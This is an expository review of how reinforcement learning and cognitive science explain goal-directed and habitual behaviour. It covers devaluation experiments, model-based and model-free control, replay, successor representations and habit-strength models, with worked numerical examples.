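# Planning, goals and habits in reinforcement learning and cognitive science

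## What each field means by goals, plans and habits

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how an agent can learn to behave well from reward. An agent is anything that observes its situation and acts on it, such as a rat, a person, a robot or a chess program. Cognitive science studies how human and animal minds take in the world, remember it and use what they remember. The two fields overlap on an old question from psychology, whether a given behaviour is goal-directed or habitual. A goal-directed action is one an agent chooses because it expects the action to produce an outcome it currently wants. A habit is a learned response that a situation triggers whether or not the agent still wants the outcome.

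Researchers mostly accept that distinction but disagree about the mechanisms behind it. Much of the work since 2005 starts from a proposal that links it to a distinction in computer science between agents that plan with a model of their world and agents that act on stored estimates of how rewarding actions are. Critics think a habit may be something simpler, such as a response that has become likely through repetition, or a compressed version of the rule the agent uses to choose actions.

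### A rat that keeps pressing

A hungry rat learns that pressing a lever brings a food pellet. After long training, an experimenter removes the lever and feeds the rat pellets followed by a drug that causes nausea, so the rat stops eating them. When the experimenter returns the lever, the rat still presses it.

This is what we would expect if Edward Thorndike, an early theorist of animal learning, was right. He held that reward strengthens a link between a stimulus and a response, now called a stimulus-response association. *Model-based decision making and model-free learning* (Drummond and Niv, 2024) explains that the reward strengthens this link without becoming part of what the animal has learned. The sight of the lever triggers the press, and spoiling the pellets leaves the link intact because the pellets are not part of it.

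Edward Tolman thought that animals learn more than this: the rat learns that pressing leads to pellets (a response-outcome association), and more generally builds a "cognitive map" of what leads to what. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) reviews the early evidence. Rats that had wandered through a maze with no reward in it later learned the way to food faster than rats new to the maze, so they must have learned the layout without reinforcement. Rats also tended to hesitate at choice points and look back and forth, and those that did so more were better learners. The hesitation faded with practice, which Tolman took as a sign that search through the map was being replaced by something more automatic.

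Mazes were poorly suited to settling the argument. An experimenter can hardly control everything a running rat sees, and navigation may draw on special-purpose spatial abilities. A rat may also simply approach things it associates with food, regardless of what approaching them achieves. Dolan and Dayan describe how the next generation of researchers switched to levers for these reasons. Rats behaved as Tolman expected after moderate training and as Thorndike expected after extensive training. The question therefore became which account fits a particular action at a particular time, rather than which is true of learning in general.

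The standard version of that narrower question comes from the psychologist Anthony Dickinson and his collaborators, who set two criteria for calling an action goal-directed. The behaviour must reflect knowledge of the relation between the action and its consequence, and the animal must want that consequence when it chooses the action. A rat's lever press is therefore not goal-directed if the rat doesn't know that the lever supplies pellets, or if it knows this but doesn't want pellets at the time.

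Habits can be very sensitive to the agent's current situation, but they don't adjust when the purpose of the action changes. Drummond and Niv give the example of someone who has moved house and, while chatting to a friend, walks home to the old address. The walker still turns at the correct intersections for that route.

### Devaluation and contingency tests

Lever pressing looks the same whichever association drives it, so an experimenter has to change something that affects only one of them. Outcome devaluation reduces the value of the outcome. The experimenter trains the animal to press for food pellets, then removes the lever and devalues the pellets, either by pairing them with illness or by letting the animal eat its fill. The experimenter then returns the lever and counts presses. An animal that presses because it expects and wants the pellets should slow down at once, while one that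 presses because of a stimulus-response link should carry on, since neither the stimulus nor the response occurred while the pellets were being devalued.

In the final stage, the lever delivers nothing, which psychologists call testing in extinction. If the lever still delivered pellets, a habit-driven rat would press it, get a pellet that now disgusts it, and learn within a few tries that pressing turns out badly. It would soon press as little as a goal-directed rat, and the experimenter could not tell them apart. Without pellets, any immediate difference in pressing must come from combining two things the animal learned separately, that the lever gives pellets and that pellets are now bad.

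Unrewarded pressing declines anyway, so researchers need to compare animals whose outcome was devalued with animals whose outcome kept its value. *A Theory of Actions and Habits* (2019) describes a version of this test in which rats earned one type of pellet by pressing and received another type free. If knowledge of what the lever produces controls pressing, devaluing the earned pellet should reduce pressing more than devaluing the free one, and it did. Sickness and a general dislike of the chamber should affect both groups, so they are poor explanations of the difference.

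An outcome can also become more valuable. Dolan and Dayan describe thirsty rats that learned to press a lever, some for plain water and others for a sodium solution. When the experimenters later deprived both groups of salt and tested them without any liquid, the sodium group pressed more. Those rats had evidently learned that their drink contained sodium, even though they had not needed salt during training.

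Contingency degradation breaks the link between the action and the outcome without making the outcome less attractive. Usually, food becomes just as available without a press as with one, so a goal-directed animal no longer has a reason to press and should press less. A harsher version reverses the link, so that pressing makes the animal lose food it would otherwise get. The results are a little harder to interpret than those from devaluation, because the animal normally has to experience the new arrangement to discover it, and almost any kind of learner will adjust with enough experience. Most of the information therefore comes from how quickly the animal adjusts.

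Both tests also give clearer evidence against habit than for it. If behaviour changes after devaluation, the outcome's value was influencing it to some extent, but unchanged behaviour can have explanations other than habit. *Motivational control of habits* (Eder, Mitschke and colleagues, 2025) lists some that could apply in human studies: the devaluation may have been too weak (a person full of chocolate can still like chocolate), or the participant may be pursuing some further goal during the test. It cites an earlier experiment that devalued lemonade with a foul-tasting additive. Cues associated with lemonade stopped increasing people's efforts to earn it when they had to drink it straight after the test, but not when they had to drink it later. A purely stimulus-driven response should not depend on when people have to drink the lemonade, which suggests that some apparent habits persist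 because people have too little reason to override them.

### The Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning starts from a formal description of the agent's problem, the Markov decision process. It has five parts:

- a set of states $s$, the situations the agent can be in;
- a set of actions $a$ available in each state;
- transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
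- a reward function $R(s,a,s')$, a number for how good or bad that step is;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. If earlier history also matters, the modeller has to include the relevant part of it in the state.

The agent tries to collect as much discounted reward as it can over time. From step $t$ onward that total, the return, is

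$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

A policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a state under a policy, $V^{\pi}(s)$, is the expected return if the agent starts in that state and follows the policy. The value of an action in a state, $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$, is the expected return if the agent takes that action there and follows the policy afterwards.

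Values have a recursive structure, and nearly every algorithm in the field exploits it. The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, expresses it:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^{\pi}(s')\big]$$

In words, a state is worth the reward expected on the next step plus the discounted worth of wherever that step leads, averaged over the actions the agent might take and the places it might land. For an agent that always picks the best action, the matching equation for action values replaces the average over next actions with a maximum:

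$$Q^{*}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^{*}(s',a')\big]$$

In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, Daw, Niv and Dayan represent the lever task in this scheme with four states. From the starting state, pressing the lever leads to "food delivered", while going to the food tray too early leads to "no reward". From "food delivered", going to the tray leads to "food obtained", which carries a reward of 1, and pressing again leads to "no reward". With a discount factor of 0.9, the first press has a value of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, because going to the tray once food is there has a value of 1. Going to the tray at the start has a value of 0.

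An agent that lacks the transition probabilities cannot do that sum. It can still learn the values by correcting its guesses one step at a time, with the temporal-difference error:

$$\delta_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

This is the standard form of a reward prediction error. It compares the agent's previous prediction with the reward it has since received plus its new prediction. The agent then moves the old estimate part of the way towards the new one, $V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,\delta_t$, where the learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far. The same correction works for action values, with the highest available $Q$ in the next state replacing $V(s_{t+1})$.

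Suppose the rat begins with every action value at zero and learns at a rate of 0.5. On its first successful trial, the press produces no error because it leads to a state whose actions still have zero value. The trip to the tray produces an error of 1, and its value rises to 0.5. On the second trial, the press leads to a state where going to the tray has a value of 0.5, so the press's error is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and its value rises to 0.225. Over repeated trials, credit for the food spreads back from the tray to the lever. According to Dolan and Dayan, much evidence links brief bursts of activity in the brain's dopamine neurons to an error signal of this kind.

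### Control with and without a model

In model-based control, an agent chooses actions using a learned model of what they lead to. The model consists of estimates of $P$ and $R$. The agent works out values when it needs them, by following possible sequences of actions forward and adding up the rewards along the way. Reinforcement learning researchers call this computation planning. Their usage differs slightly from the everyday one, in which a plan is a list of steps someone has settled on. An agent can plan in the technical sense, take one action, and then plan again from scratch.

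Model-free control means choosing actions by values stored from past reward, without consulting a model. The agent looks up the stored value of each action in its current state, which Daw and colleagues call a cached value, and favours the action with the highest. This lookup takes almost no computation, whereas the computation needed to search through possible futures grows rapidly with every extra step. However, temporal-difference learning needs many trials before the stored values are accurate.

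In theory, the devaluation test clearly separates the two kinds of control. After training, both agents give the first press a value of about 0.9. The experimenter then makes the pellet unpleasant, so that eating it counts as −1. The model-based agent changes one entry in its reward function, and the next time it plans, it calculates the value of pressing as 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9 and stops pressing. The model-free agent has not computed a prediction error for pressing, because there was no lever to press while the pellets were being devalued. Its stored value is still 0.9, so it presses. It can't correct that value by further computation because, as Drummond and Niv point out, a cached value is a single sum of everything the agent expects to follow, and the agent has no record of which part of the sum came from the pellets.

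Contingency degradation changes the model's transition probabilities $P$, whereas devaluation changes its rewards $R$. A model-based agent can revise its choices as soon as it learns the new transitions, but a model-free agent first has to experience the consequences of its own actions again.

Dolan and Dayan treat these two forms of control as the ends of a spectrum, and some methods belong at neither end. Drummond and Niv mention an agent that recalls one past episode that went well and repeats it, which would be sensible when the agent has too little experience for either planning or stored averages.

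### The proposed mapping

Dickinson's criteria for goal-directed action require knowledge of what an action leads to and a current desire for that outcome. A model-based agent has corresponding estimates of transitions and rewards. Thorndike's rat responds without representing the outcome, as does a model-free agent, which acts on cached values. Daw and colleagues explicitly identified goal-directed control with model-based control and habitual control with model-free control.

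The mapping gave researchers who already used reinforcement learning models of the brain a ready-made second algorithm to go with the model-free one. Earlier the same year, Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) had argued in a manuscript, *Actions, Policies, Values, and the Basal Ganglia*, that model-free theories explain a good deal about dopamine and behaviour but give an incomplete picture of how the brain controls action. Psychologists, who had long appealed to at least two control systems, gained models that they could simulate and fit to individual choices. They also gained a reason why one brain should contain both systems. Each system makes different errors, so relying on whichever is more certain at the moment could help. The pairing became so common that people often use the two sets of terms interchangeably, as Miller, Ludvig and colleagues observe in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed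 decision-making*. Researchers have also carried it into work on addiction, impulsivity and moral judgment.

Miller and colleagues think the match between model-free learning and habit is incomplete at best. A cached value is an estimate of future reward, whereas Thorndike's stimulus-response link contains no estimate. An older tradition, with support from more recent work, holds that habits form through repetition whether or not the repeated action was rewarded. If that is right, model-free learning is not a theory of habit, and might belong with goal-directed control as another way of acting on expected reward. Miller and colleagues add that brain areas for habitual and goal-directed behaviour separate fairly well in animal studies, while the areas that track model-based and model-free quantities overlap heavily. Devaluation alone cannot settle whether habits are cached values or bare stimulus-response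 links, because both predict that a well-trained rat will keep pressing the lever.

### Two meanings of "goal"

The mapping can also hide a difference in how the two fields use the word "goal". In reinforcement learning, the reward function specifies the goal, and researchers usually assume that any purpose can be expressed as maximising the total of some numerical reward. The reward function is part of the task description, and the agent need not represent it. In this sense, a model-free agent has a goal just as much as a model-based one does, and the two can share the same goal while differing only in how they compute which actions to take.

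In psychology, an animal has a goal when it represents an outcome and wants it. A rat that keeps pressing a lever for pellets that now disgust it has no such goal, even though it learned to press through a process that maximised reward. Someone who takes "goal-directed" in the engineer's sense, as maximising reward, will find it strange to label a reward-maximising agent's behaviour a "habit". A psychologist may see an agent's high score and credit it with aims that nobody has tested for.

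The two vocabularies are hard to reconcile on motivation. Dolan and Dayan treat it as part of the reward, so water is worth more when the animal is thirsty. A modeller could equally well include hunger in the state. But then a model-free agent that had pressed the lever both when hungry and when full would have a separate cached value for each condition, and could pass a devaluation test by satiety without a model. Such a test can therefore show whether an animal is using a model only if the animal has not already learned what pressing is worth when full.

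### Kinds of evidence

Animal experiments provide the strongest evidence about causes because experimenters control an animal's entire training history and can damage or silence particular brain regions to see which kind of behaviour remains. However, the findings are mostly about very simple actions.

In the laboratory, researchers can change the value of an outcome for human volunteers with a single sentence of instruction, but few volunteers will practise a task long enough to form a persistent habit. Records of daily life capture habits built up over months or years, but they seldom include a devaluation test. Health psychologists often measure habit by asking people how automatic an action feels, which may not be what the lever experiments measure.

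In another line of work, people make long series of choices and researchers fit learning models to those choices. Researchers can then estimate how much each person relies on each form of control, provided the models they compare include the right explanation. If people are using a different strategy, researchers will attribute their choices to whichever model most resembles it.

Researchers can know an artificial agent's reward function exactly, and they can inspect or alter the agent's internals. Experiments on these agents can show that an algorithm is enough to produce planning or habit-like persistence, but they don't establish whether brains use that algorithm. Studies of how people infer goals from behaviour measure what an observer can work out from the outside. An observer who watches the rat at its lever will very likely conclude that it wants the food.

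## Theory: planning with a model and acting on stored values

A theory that treats habits as stored values has to explain why an agent that can plan would ever rely on them, and what the agent does when planning and a stored value favour different actions. The main theories all use the terms states, actions and values, and a small example shows where they differ.

### Two levers

Suppose a rat has two levers. The left one gives pellets, worth 10 to the rat, and the right one gives sugar water, worth 6. Each press leads immediately to its outcome, so discounting doesn't matter. After training, model-based and model-free agents both value the left press at 10 and the right press at 6, so both press left. The experimenter then devalues the pellets to 0, away from the levers.

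The model-based agent recalculates, gets 0 for left and 6 for right, and presses right at the first opportunity. The model-free agent still has a 10 stored for the left lever. With a learning rate of 0.2, every press that brings nothing of value moves that number a fifth of the way towards zero:

$$10 \rightarrow 8 \rightarrow 6.4 \rightarrow 5.12$$

The left lever's value falls below 6 only after three wasted presses, so the agent first tries the right lever on its fourth press. The calculation is the same whether the left lever gives a worthless pellet or nothing. If the experimenter tests in extinction, though, the right lever gives nothing either. One press lowers its value to 4.8, below the left lever's 5.12, and the agent goes back to the left. From then on it alternates while both values shrink, so the first few presses of such a test are the informative ones.

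### Letting the surer controller decide

Daw and colleagues built their 2005 model on the idea that the brain should follow whichever controller has the less uncertain estimate. Each controller therefore has to estimate how wrong its values might be as well as the values themselves.

Their model-based controller, which searches a branching tree of possible futures, keeps a probability distribution over possible transition and reward probabilities. This gives a distribution over the value of each action. The model-free controller keeps a distribution over each cached value directly. A controller's uncertainty about an action is the variance of its distribution over that action's value. Uncertainty is different from risk. A lever that delivers a reward half the time is risky, but an agent that knows this rate exactly has no uncertainty about the lever's value.

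The arbitration rule takes the average estimate of whichever controller has the smaller variance:

$$Q(s,a)=\begin{cases}\bar{Q}_{\text{tree}}(s,a) & \text{if } \mathrm{Var}_{\text{tree}}(s,a)<\mathrm{Var}_{\text{cache}}(s,a)\\ \bar{Q}_{\text{cache}}(s,a) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The agent then chooses actions with probabilities proportional to $e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$, where a larger $\beta$ makes it choose the action with the highest $Q$ more often. For the left lever after devaluation, the tree gives a value of 0 and the cache gives 10. The rule uses one of these values, although Daw and colleagues mention that it could use a weighted average.

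Early in training, the planner's value estimates have lower variance than the cache's, even if both controllers start out equally uncertain. A single observation about the food tray immediately changes the planner's value for every action that leads there, whereas cached values update one step at a time, backward from the tray. Both variances shrink with more training but never reach zero, because the agent allows for changes in the task by giving old observations less and less weight.

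The planner also makes errors that practice does not remove. Searching a large tree means skipping some branches, and Daw and colleagues model the resulting inaccuracy as noise that builds up with every step of the search. Reading out a stored value adds no such noise. In their simulations of a single lever, the stored values therefore eventually become more certain than the planner's estimates and take control of the lever press, which then stops responding to devaluation.

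The same rule predicts two exceptions. Entering the food tray is one step closer to the reward than pressing the lever, so evaluating it takes less search and the planner continues to control it. If the rat can press a lever for one food or pull a chain for another, its experience is spread over more states and actions, so each cached value is based on fewer recent experiences. The planner uses data more efficiently, so it keeps control even after long training.

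Both exceptions match results from rats, but the evidence for tray entry is fairly weak. In the experiment that Daw and colleagues reproduce, the difference was significant only when the normal rats were pooled with two groups that had brain lesions. Daw and colleagues also designed their simulations to match the qualitative pattern and did not fit them to actual response rates, so the simulations show that uncertainty could produce the pattern but don't rule out other causes.

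Some rats stop working for a devalued food only if they have already tasted it in its devalued state. On the usual account, the goal-directed system needs the taste to learn the new value. Daw and colleagues suggest that the taste makes the planner's estimates more certain, which helps the planner control behavior instead of the caching system. If they are right, rats with a disabled caching system should not need the taste.

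### Paying for time to think

In this model, the planner runs constantly, even when the agent ignores its output. In *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011) object that a habitual choice would then take as long as a planned one. But reaction times fall with practice, as does the hesitation Tolman saw in rats at choice points. In the alternative that Keramati and colleagues propose, the agent decides whether planning is worth the time before it starts to plan.

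Planning is only useful if it changes the choice. That can happen if the action that looks best turns out to be worse than the runner-up, or if some other action turns out to be better than the one that looks best. The cached distributions already contain the chances of both. If $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are the average cached values of the best and second-best actions, the value of perfect information (VPI) about an action is

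$$\mathrm{VPI}(a)=\begin{cases}\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\;Q_2-q)\big] & \text{if } a \text{ looks best}\\ \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\;q-Q_1)\big] & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $q$ is the action's true value, drawn from its cached distribution. The cost of planning is $\bar{R}\tau$, the average reward per unit of time multiplied by the time that planning takes. The agent plans when the benefit exceeds the cost and otherwise uses the cached average.

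Suppose the agent plans only when the value of perfect information exceeds 0.2, and the cached values of the two levers are normally distributed with means of 10 and 6. Early in training, both distributions have a standard deviation of 4 and overlap considerably. The value of perfect information is about 0.33 for either lever, so the agent plans. Later, the standard deviation has shrunk to 1 and the value of perfect information is below 0.00001, so the agent relies on the cache. If the experimenter devalues the pellets then, the agent keeps pressing the left lever.

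Daw and colleagues' model predicts the opposite for this rat. The rat has two actions with two different outcomes, so the planner should keep control and the rat should switch at once. If both outcomes are worth 10, the curves overlap however long training lasts, the value of perfect information stays at about 0.4, and Keramati and colleagues also predict goal-directed behaviour. The relevant experiment had used outcomes of equal value. When Keramati and colleagues published, they knew of no test with clearly unequal outcomes on two levers available at the same time.

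In simulations of the ordinary one-lever task, the agent had 40 or 240 training trials before devaluation. After 40 trials it was still planning, and its preference for the lever vanished immediately after devaluation. Planning time fell to zero after roughly 100 trials, so the agent with 240 trials showed no immediate change. It started planning again later in the unrewarded test. Without rewards, the average reward rate fell, so the agent gave up less reward by taking time to plan. The cached values also drew closer together, which made planning more useful. The model thus predicts that a habitual rat will slow down and deliberate some time after devaluation. The earlier model doesn't predict this delay, because its planner never stops.

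The model also explains why extra options slow down novices but not well-practised people, although it predicts that reaction time increases linearly with the number of options, while experiments find a logarithmic increase. Its main weakness is the assumption that the planner always has the true values. The model uses the planner even at the start of a new task, when the planner has no information about the task.

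Planning may have disadvantages besides the time it takes. In *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Kool, Cushman and Gershman include the lost chance to use the same mental resources for another task. They propose that the brain tracks how much reward each controller obtains in a given task and subtracts an extra penalty from the planner's total. If so, people should plan more when planning brings enough additional reward to outweigh the penalty.

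### Training stored values offline

So far the agent has had to press the lever to correct its cached value. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture removes that restriction. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) explain in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* that a Dyna agent learns from real experience in the usual way, but between real steps it also draws sample transitions from a learned model or from memory. It applies the same temporal-difference update to these samples as to real transitions.

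If the rat rests between the devaluation and the test, a Dyna agent can sample "press left, get a pellet" from its model, using the pellet's new value of 0. Three samples lower the stored value of pressing left to 8, then 6.4, then 5.12, so the agent presses right on the first real trial. Without the rest, it makes the same three wasted presses as any model-free agent. A planner that searches at the moment of choice doesn't need the rest, but it needs time once the levers appear. Interrupting the rest period should therefore harm a Dyna agent's performance, and rushing the choice should harm the planner's.

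An agent with many memories has to choose which ones to sample. Prioritised sweeping, an older method from artificial intelligence, starts from surprises. *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* explains that if a state turns out better or worse than predicted, the values of the states and actions leading to it probably need correcting too, so the agent should update those next. Good and bad surprises of the same size get the same priority.

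Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw combined this idea with Dyna to explain replay, the reactivation in the brain of sequences from past experience, which researchers have often recorded in the hippocampus of resting rats. *Exploring replay* sets out their scheme, in which each replayed experience updates one stored action value. An update deserves priority if it will improve what the agent does, in a situation the agent is going to meet:

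$$\text{priority} = \text{gain} \times \text{need}$$

Need is the number of times the agent expects to visit the state, with later visits counting for less. Gain is the extra reward per visit that results from the change in policy:

$$\text{gain}=\sum_{a}\big[\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)-\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)\big]\,Q_{\text{new}}(s,a)$$

Suppose a rat always chooses the lever with the higher stored value, and a replay completely overwrites the old value. Replaying the left press after devaluation lowers its value from 10 to 0, so the rat will now press right and get 6 instead of 0, a gain of 6. If the rat expects to visit the levers about two more times, the need is 2 and the priority is 6 × 2 = 12. If the pellets had instead improved from 10 to 20, the gain would be zero, because the rat was already going to press left. Prioritised sweeping would rank the two changes equally, because both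 change the value by 10.

The rule also predicts the order of replay. Just after a surprising reward, gain is high for the actions that led to it, so replay should run backwards from the reward. Before the animal sets out, need is highest for the places just ahead, so replay should run forwards.

Mattar and Daw's rule requires the agent to know what an update would do before deciding whether to make it. *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure* describes an agent that avoids this problem by choosing memories based on the structure of the environment and how often it has had each experience. Early in learning, the resulting sequences are often the ones Mattar and Daw's rule would pick, and the agent learns nearly as well.

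The other difficulty comes from recordings of human brain activity. *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation* (Wimmer, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports more replay of possible future paths before a choice when planning was more useful, much as the rule would suggest. After people saw the result of their choice, however, replay favoured paths they had visited less recently, which are not obviously the paths with the highest need. Replay may partly serve to keep memories from fading, in which case no rule about future reward will explain all of it.

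### Storing where actions lead

Need is a prediction of which states the agent will visit, and an agent can store such predictions for every state. The resulting table is the successor representation, which the neuroscientist Peter Dayan introduced. Each entry is the expected discounted number of visits to state $s'$ for an agent that starts in $s$ and follows policy $\pi$:

$$M^{\pi}(s,s')=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\mathbb{1}(s_t=s')\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big]$$

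where $\mathbb{1}(s_t=s')$ is 1 if the agent is in $s'$ at time $t$ and 0 otherwise. The agent separately stores $w(s')$, the immediate reward it expects in each state. The value of a state is then a single weighted sum, with no search:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\sum_{s'}M^{\pi}(s,s')\,w(s')$$

In the two-lever example, the rat has stored the prediction that a left press leads to pellets once and never to sugar water, so the value of a left press is 1 × 10 + 0 × 6 = 10. When the rat learns that pellets are worthless, $w$ for pellets drops to 0. The same sum now gives 0 for left and 6 for right, so the rat switches to the right lever the next time it faces the choice. A successor agent therefore passes the standard test for goal-directed action without looking ahead through a model.

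It fails if the transitions change. Suppose each lever now opens a tray, with pellets (again worth 10) in the left one and sugar water in the right. After training, the experimenter swaps the contents and lets the rat eat from each tray without access to the levers. The agent updates a state's row only when it passes through that state, so it corrects its predictions for the trays but not for the lever presses. At the levers it still computes 10 for left and 6 for right, presses left, and gets sugar water. A planner would link the left lever to the left tray and the left tray to sugar water, and would press right.

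Russek and colleagues show the same failure in a simulated maze. After learning beside a new barrier that the way is blocked, the agent still walks towards it from the start of the maze. They tried a wide range of parameter settings, and the method failed with all of them. Experimenters can use such failures to identify the algorithm regardless of its learning rate.

One remedy is to store the one-step transitions and rebuild $M$ from them when the agent makes a choice. This agent handles the swapped trays, but it can still choose wrongly because $M$ depends on its past policy. Suppose the right tray also holds a dry biscuit, worth 0, that the rat has learned to leave alone. If the biscuit becomes worth 20, the agent still predicts only sugar water from the right lever, so it values that lever at 6 and presses left for 10. Russek and colleagues call their maze version of this problem policy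 revaluation. The dependence on past behaviour may also be informative about animals. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* applies the method to what animals learn while exploring without reward.

Another remedy, borrowed from Dyna, uses replay to correct the successor predictions, assuming that the agent will take the best available action at each later step. With 10,000 replayed samples, Russek and colleagues' agent solved both the policy problem and the barrier problem. With too few samples, it still handles devaluation because it stores rewards separately, whereas ordinary Dyna fails all these tests. Shortening or disrupting the rest before the test should therefore distinguish the two methods.

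### A default policy and the cost of leaving it

Planning is hard because the best action now depends on the best action at the next step, which depends on the one after that, as the biscuit example shows. The successor representation avoids this problem by assuming that later choices will follow the old policy. Piray and Daw (2021), in *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, adapt a method from control engineering that makes a less strict assumption. The agent has a default policy $\pi^{d}$ and incurs a penalty at each step for departing from it. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the chosen policy and the default, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

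For one choice between two levers, the policy with the best balance of reward and cost is

$$\pi^{*}(a)=\frac{\pi^{d}(a)\,e^{r(a)}}{\sum_{b}\pi^{d}(b)\,e^{r(b)}}$$

with rewards measured in the same units as the cost. If the default is to press each lever half the time, then after the pellets lose their value the agent presses left about once in 400 tries. Now suppose that long training has produced a default of pressing left 99% of the time. Switching entirely to the right lever would cost 4.6, most of the 6 that the sugar water is worth. The best compromise is to press right about 80% of the time and left about 20%. If the sugar water were worth only 2, the agent would press left 93% of the time.

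The rat changes its behaviour at once but not completely, and it makes fewer slips when more is at stake. An agent that only planned, or only used stored values, would not show this pattern. Piray and Daw suggest that the same penalty could explain other partial failures of control, such as the errors people make in the Stroop task, where they have to name the ink colour of a word for a different colour.

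In tasks with many steps, the cost has a mathematical benefit. It replaces the search for the best action at every later step with a kind of average, so the agent can find all the values at once with a linear equation:

$$e^{\mathbf{v}^{*}}=\mathbf{M}\mathbf{P}\,e^{\mathbf{r}}$$

Here $\mathbf{r}$ lists the rewards at the possible end points, $\mathbf{P}$ gives the chances of stepping to each of them, and $\mathbf{M}$, the default representation, measures how close states are to one another under the default policy. Because $\mathbf{M}$ does not depend on the rewards at the end points, the agent can reuse it when its goals change. The method solves the biscuit problem because an even default policy includes some chance of eating the biscuit. A new barrier requires a correction to $\mathbf{M}$, but the agent can calculate this with little computation and without relearning the map. In simulated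 decision trees with seven levels of choices and random penalties, the method found paths with a total penalty close to the smallest possible.

Piray and Daw also make a prediction about grid cells, neurons near the hippocampus that fire in a regular pattern as an animal moves through space. If these cells encode a successor representation, their pattern should change when the animal starts taking new routes, whereas if they encode a default representation, it should change only when the layout does. In an earlier experiment, walls that formed a hairpin maze altered the pattern, but training rats to run the same hairpin route in an open space did not. The result favours a map that is independent of current behaviour, at least in those cells.

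The method overrates gambles because it treats the agent as able to choose its next state. Piray and Daw give the example of a state where every action leads to +10 or −10 with equal probability. Its true value is 0, but with a uniform default policy the equation gives about 9.3, so the agent prefers the gamble to a better alternative.

### From two systems to degrees of reuse

The methods differ in which changes they can handle on the first attempt, before the agent has acted in the new situation.

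| Method | Outcome devalued | Transitions changed | Better option at a later choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached values | No | No | No |
| Dyna, too little replay | No | No | No |
| Dyna, enough replay | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Successor representation | Yes | No | No |
| Successor representation, rebuilt at choice | Yes | Yes | No |
| Successor representation, enough replay | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Linear reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes, after a correction | Yes |
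| Full search | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A strict division into two systems leaves out the middle rows and fits awkwardly with findings about dopamine. In the standard account, dopamine carries the prediction error that trains cached values, and a planner that adds up rewards along a search path doesn't need that signal. Russek and colleagues review evidence that dopamine nevertheless affects apparently model-based choices. Its involvement in both kinds of behaviour is much less surprising if the brain applies one learning rule to two kinds of input, the current state for habits and successor predictions for more flexible behaviour.

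Planning and caching also work well together. Daw and colleagues pointed out that an agent can search a few steps ahead and use cached values for the steps after that. Kool and colleagues give the example of a commuter who checks the traffic report out of habit and then uses it to plan a route.

Piray and Daw therefore describe flexibility and habit as results of the same strategy, the reuse of earlier computation. A cached value reuses the most, since it combines the path, the rewards and the later choices in one fixed number. A successor representation does not fix the rewards, a default representation fixes neither the rewards nor the later choices, and a one-step model stores only local facts. Storing more makes choices faster, but more of what is stored can go out of date. On this view, a habit is a computation that the agent keeps using after the facts behind it have changed. The default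 policy fits the idea of a stored value only loosely, however, because it records how likely an action is, not how much it is worth.

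## Theory: habits as repeated or compressed behaviour

Several theories treat a habit as something like a default policy. The agent stores what it tends to do in a situation, and reward matters mainly because it shaped the behaviour the agent now repeats. The theories disagree about how the tendency forms and how the agent departs from it.

### Learning from actions alone

*Habits without Values* (Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig, 2019) models habits as stimulus-response links, the traditional idea, rather than as cached values.

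One objection to cached values concerns contingency degradation. Collingwood (2025), in *A Computational Model of Habits in the Brain*, notes that Amir Dezfouli and Bernard Balleine had made the same argument earlier. Suppose pressing the lever now delays food that would otherwise arrive. A model-free agent learns from every press and every pause, so it finds that pausing brings more reward and soon stops pressing. Rats with long training take much longer to stop, a mismatch that the devaluation test doesn't reveal.

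In Miller and colleagues' model, each action in each situation has a habit strength $H$, which changes after every choice:

$$H \leftarrow H + \alpha\,(a - H)$$

Here $a$ is 1 if the agent just took the action and 0 if it did something else. The difference $a - H$ is the action prediction error, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The rule does not include reward. If $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the rat's strength of pressing starts at zero, it rises to 0.1 after one press, about 0.65 after 10 and 0.995 after 50.

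A model-free agent could learn at the same rate from a pellet worth 1. As long as every press earns a pellet, its cached value follows the same curve as the habit strength, so both are 0.65 after ten presses. If the lever then stops delivering pellets, one more press raises the habit strength to 0.69 and lowers the cached value to 0.59. After ten unrewarded presses, the habit strength is 0.88 and the cached value is 0.23. This is the clearest difference between the two theories, and an experiment that only studies rewarded actions could miss it. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* (Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2024) varied repetition separately from value and found that more frequent choices became stronger habits.

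This kind of habit weakens when the agent does something else in the same situation, and missing rewards never weaken it directly. Ten presses of a different lever would reduce its strength from 0.65 to 0.23, but the habit won't make the rat press that other lever. The habit system also can't produce the first few presses, because it starts with no preferences. The model therefore needs a goal-directed controller, whose choices the habit system gradually copies.

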